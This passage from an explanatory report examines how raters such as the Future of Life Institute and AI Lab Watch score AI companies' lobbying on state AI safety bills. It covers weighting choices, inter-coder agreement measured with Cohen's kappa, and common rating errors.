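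Policy engagement was only one part of the information-sharing grade, which also covered matters such as signing voluntary commitments and answering the institute's own survey. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. A company could raise this grade by answering the survey, without changing how it lobbies.

The written summaries are more useful than the grades, though they have gaps. The policy entries for OpenAI and Anthropic omit SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill on which the two companies took opposite sides that spring. They also give no dates for the companies' endorsements of Illinois's SB 315, so readers can't tell whether the bill's outcome was still undecided when the companies endorsed it. The dispute over the Massachusetts evaluations, OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 and Anthropic's leaked federal draft all came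 after the cutoff.

The institute also treated trade associations inconsistently. On SB 315, it recorded CCIA's opposition under both Google and Meta, which are members. On SB 53, it recorded opposition from another association, TechNet, under Google but listed Meta as having "no public stance", although CCIA had registered against that bill too. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition had the same two entries for SB 53, and the update left them unchanged. The practice goes back at least to the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), as the indicator was then called, which entered associations' positions under Google for New York's RAISE Act.

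The institute has a stake in the laws it grades companies on. Its news page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules that the institute launched in early 2026. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Revanur graded information sharing. This is a good reason to read the evidence behind the grades, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. InfluenceMap and the institute are both nonprofits, so an observer should also look up their donors.

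### AI Lab Watch's record of company advocacy

Zach Stein-Perlman rated developers' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and the work of one person.

The site's page on company advocacy lists what each company did on each bill, with links to the evidence. It has no scores or weights, and it preserves distinctions that a grade would lose, such as Google's "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047. It lists trade associations under their own names and notes which companies they represent. Readers can therefore use the facts without accepting the site's conclusions, though some entries mix the two, such as the one that calls OpenAI's letter on SB 53 deceitful. The page relies on public information, and Stein-Perlman suspects that companies oppose regulation more strongly in private.

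The record is now out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, before any of the 2026 bills.

At the launch, a reader objected that Google had better security than its rating implied. Stein-Perlman agreed, and replied that security was hard to measure with objective criteria and public information. Lobbying is hard to rate for the same reason. Critics can judge the fifteen requests in the letter Anthropic published on SB 1047, but they can't judge requests that a company makes by telephone.

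### How two companies can change places

The ranking of OpenAI and Google can depend heavily on the rater's choices. Suppose a rater scores both companies on SB 1047 (2024), SB 53 (2025) and SB 315 (2026). SB 53 and SB 315 are the weaker bills because their requirements for developers are less demanding. The rater gives −2 for outright opposition to a strong bill, −1 for conditional opposition to a strong bill or any opposition to a weaker one, 0 for no known position and +1 for support.

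OpenAI gets −2 on SB 1047. It gets −1 on SB 53 for the exemption it requested, and +1 for supporting SB 315. Google gets −1 for registering "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047, and 0 on the other two bills.

| How the rater counts | OpenAI | Google | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own positions only, all bills equal | −2 | −1 | Google |
| Trade associations' positions included, all bills equal | −2 | −3 | OpenAI |
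| Own positions only, each year counting twice as much as the year before | 0 | −1 | OpenAI |
| Each year counting double, and opposition to a weak bill scored like opposition to a strong one | −2 | −1 | Google |

Google loses two points when the rater counts trade associations' positions, because CCIA opposed both SB 53 and SB 315. OpenAI's score might also fall if its memberships were known. When recent bills count more, OpenAI's support for SB 315 is worth four points, which cancels out its earlier opposition. But if the rater also treats SB 53 as seriously as SB 1047, OpenAI's score on SB 53 goes from −1 to −2, which doubles to −4 because the bill is recent, and its total is negative again.

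People could defend any of these choices. Favoring recent positions makes sense because old ones may no longer represent a company, but it also lets a company erase years of opposition with one endorsement. A company that fights even a modest bill may be especially hostile to regulation, but some weak bills deserve opposition. SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, was called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, so a rater who only counted support for "safety bills" would reward OpenAI for backing it and penalize Anthropic for opposing it.

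The selection of bills can matter even more than the weights. If the rater added OpenAI's support for SB 3444 at −2, Google would score higher than OpenAI in every row. On the original three bills, Anthropic would score higher than both companies in every row, even if the rater gave it −1 for the changes it requested to SB 1047. But if the rater added only Anthropic's leaked federal draft, at −2, Anthropic would come last whenever recent bills counted more.

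A rater should publish a combined rating only if the companies stay in the same order under reasonable changes to the weights and the list of bills. This is more likely when the rater has many bills, few missing entries and the same evidence for every company. Otherwise, it is more honest to publish the separate verdicts and let readers apply their own weights.

### Whether two raters would reach the same verdicts

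Careful weighting can't correct inaccurate scores, and raters sometimes score the same document differently. The Future of Life Institute read OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom and recorded no public stance on SB 53, while AI Lab Watch recorded opposition. The institute described Anthropic's August 2024 letter on SB 1047 as cautious support, while AI Lab Watch described the company as neutral.

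InfluenceMap says its system should give identical results no matter who does the scoring. Anyone can test a claim like this by having two people classify the same requests independently.

Suppose two coders each decide whether 40 amendment requests are dilution, and they agree on 32, or 80%. They would have agreed on some of these by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

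Here pₒ is the share of requests on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. If each coder calls half of the requests dilution, they would both say "dilution" by chance 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say "not dilution" another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5. If pₒ is 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed only as often as expected by chance.

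The same 80% agreement is much less impressive if the coders never agree on a case of dilution. If each coder calls four of the 40 requests dilution, with no overlap, they still agree on the other 32. But chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is about −0.11.

Fan and Yao checked their software in *Who Gets Heeded?* by blind coding, in which they each coded a sample of 100 independently and then settled their disagreements. The kappa between the software and the human answers was 0.82 for whether a comment addressed an obligation, but only about 0.70 for whether it supported or opposed that obligation. Agreement on dilution will probably be lower still, because coders also have to judge whether a replacement is as good as the duty it replaces.

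A low kappa often means the definitions are too vague. The coders should compare their reasons, rewrite the definitions and try again on new requests. They should also publish their first answers, since any two people can reach perfect agreement once they have discussed every case. A high kappa doesn't prove the coders are right, because two people who admire the same company may make the same mistakes. Choosing coders who disagree about the companies helps, as does removing company names from the requests.

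### Common errors and how to spot them

A rater who treats every amendment request as an attempt to weaken the bill will give the worst scores to the companies that wrote the most detailed letters. Anthropic would lose points for asking California to let outsiders test models earlier, as would the trade associations for asking that SB 53 cover small developers who build risky models. A reader can check for this error by looking for at least one request that the rater thinks improved a bill.

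Missing dates in a rating suggest that the rater trusted endorsements companies made after the outcome was settled. A rater who copied OpenAI's later list of laws it "has supported" would credit the company for supporting SB 53, though it hadn't done so when legislators voted. A rating should list the date of the deciding vote beside each endorsement.

If a first draft is too strict, almost any later change looks like a loss. The rater can check for this by repeating the comparison with a different baseline, such as existing law. If the two results differ, as they can for Anthropic's federal draft, the rater should report both.

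Some raters mistakenly judge companies by what happened to the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after Anthropic and OpenAI had sent their letters about it, so the veto shouldn't change either company's score. Similarly, SB 3444 stalled, but that doesn't make OpenAI's support for it harmless. A rater can catch this error by scoring the companies with the outcomes hidden, then revealing the outcomes and checking whether any scores change.

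Entries that don't say who acted may present a divided company as united. The Future of Life Institute's entry for OpenAI lists Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, but it also includes the company's statement that it doesn't directly fund any super PACs. Without that statement, readers might think OpenAI itself had funded it. However, a company shouldn't be able to disown its staff's official work, so Anthropic's federal draft belongs in its record.

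Favoritism often shows in the choice of verbs. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic "actively shapes the final version" of SB 1047, and that OpenAI "lobbied" European officials "to weaken parts of the AI Act". Both descriptions are accurate, but "shapes" omits that several of Anthropic's requests would have weakened SB 1047. Raters can swap the companies' names and ask whether they would still choose the same words. They should also check whether they are assuming, without evidence, that a trusted company's private requests were helpful and a distrusted company's were not.
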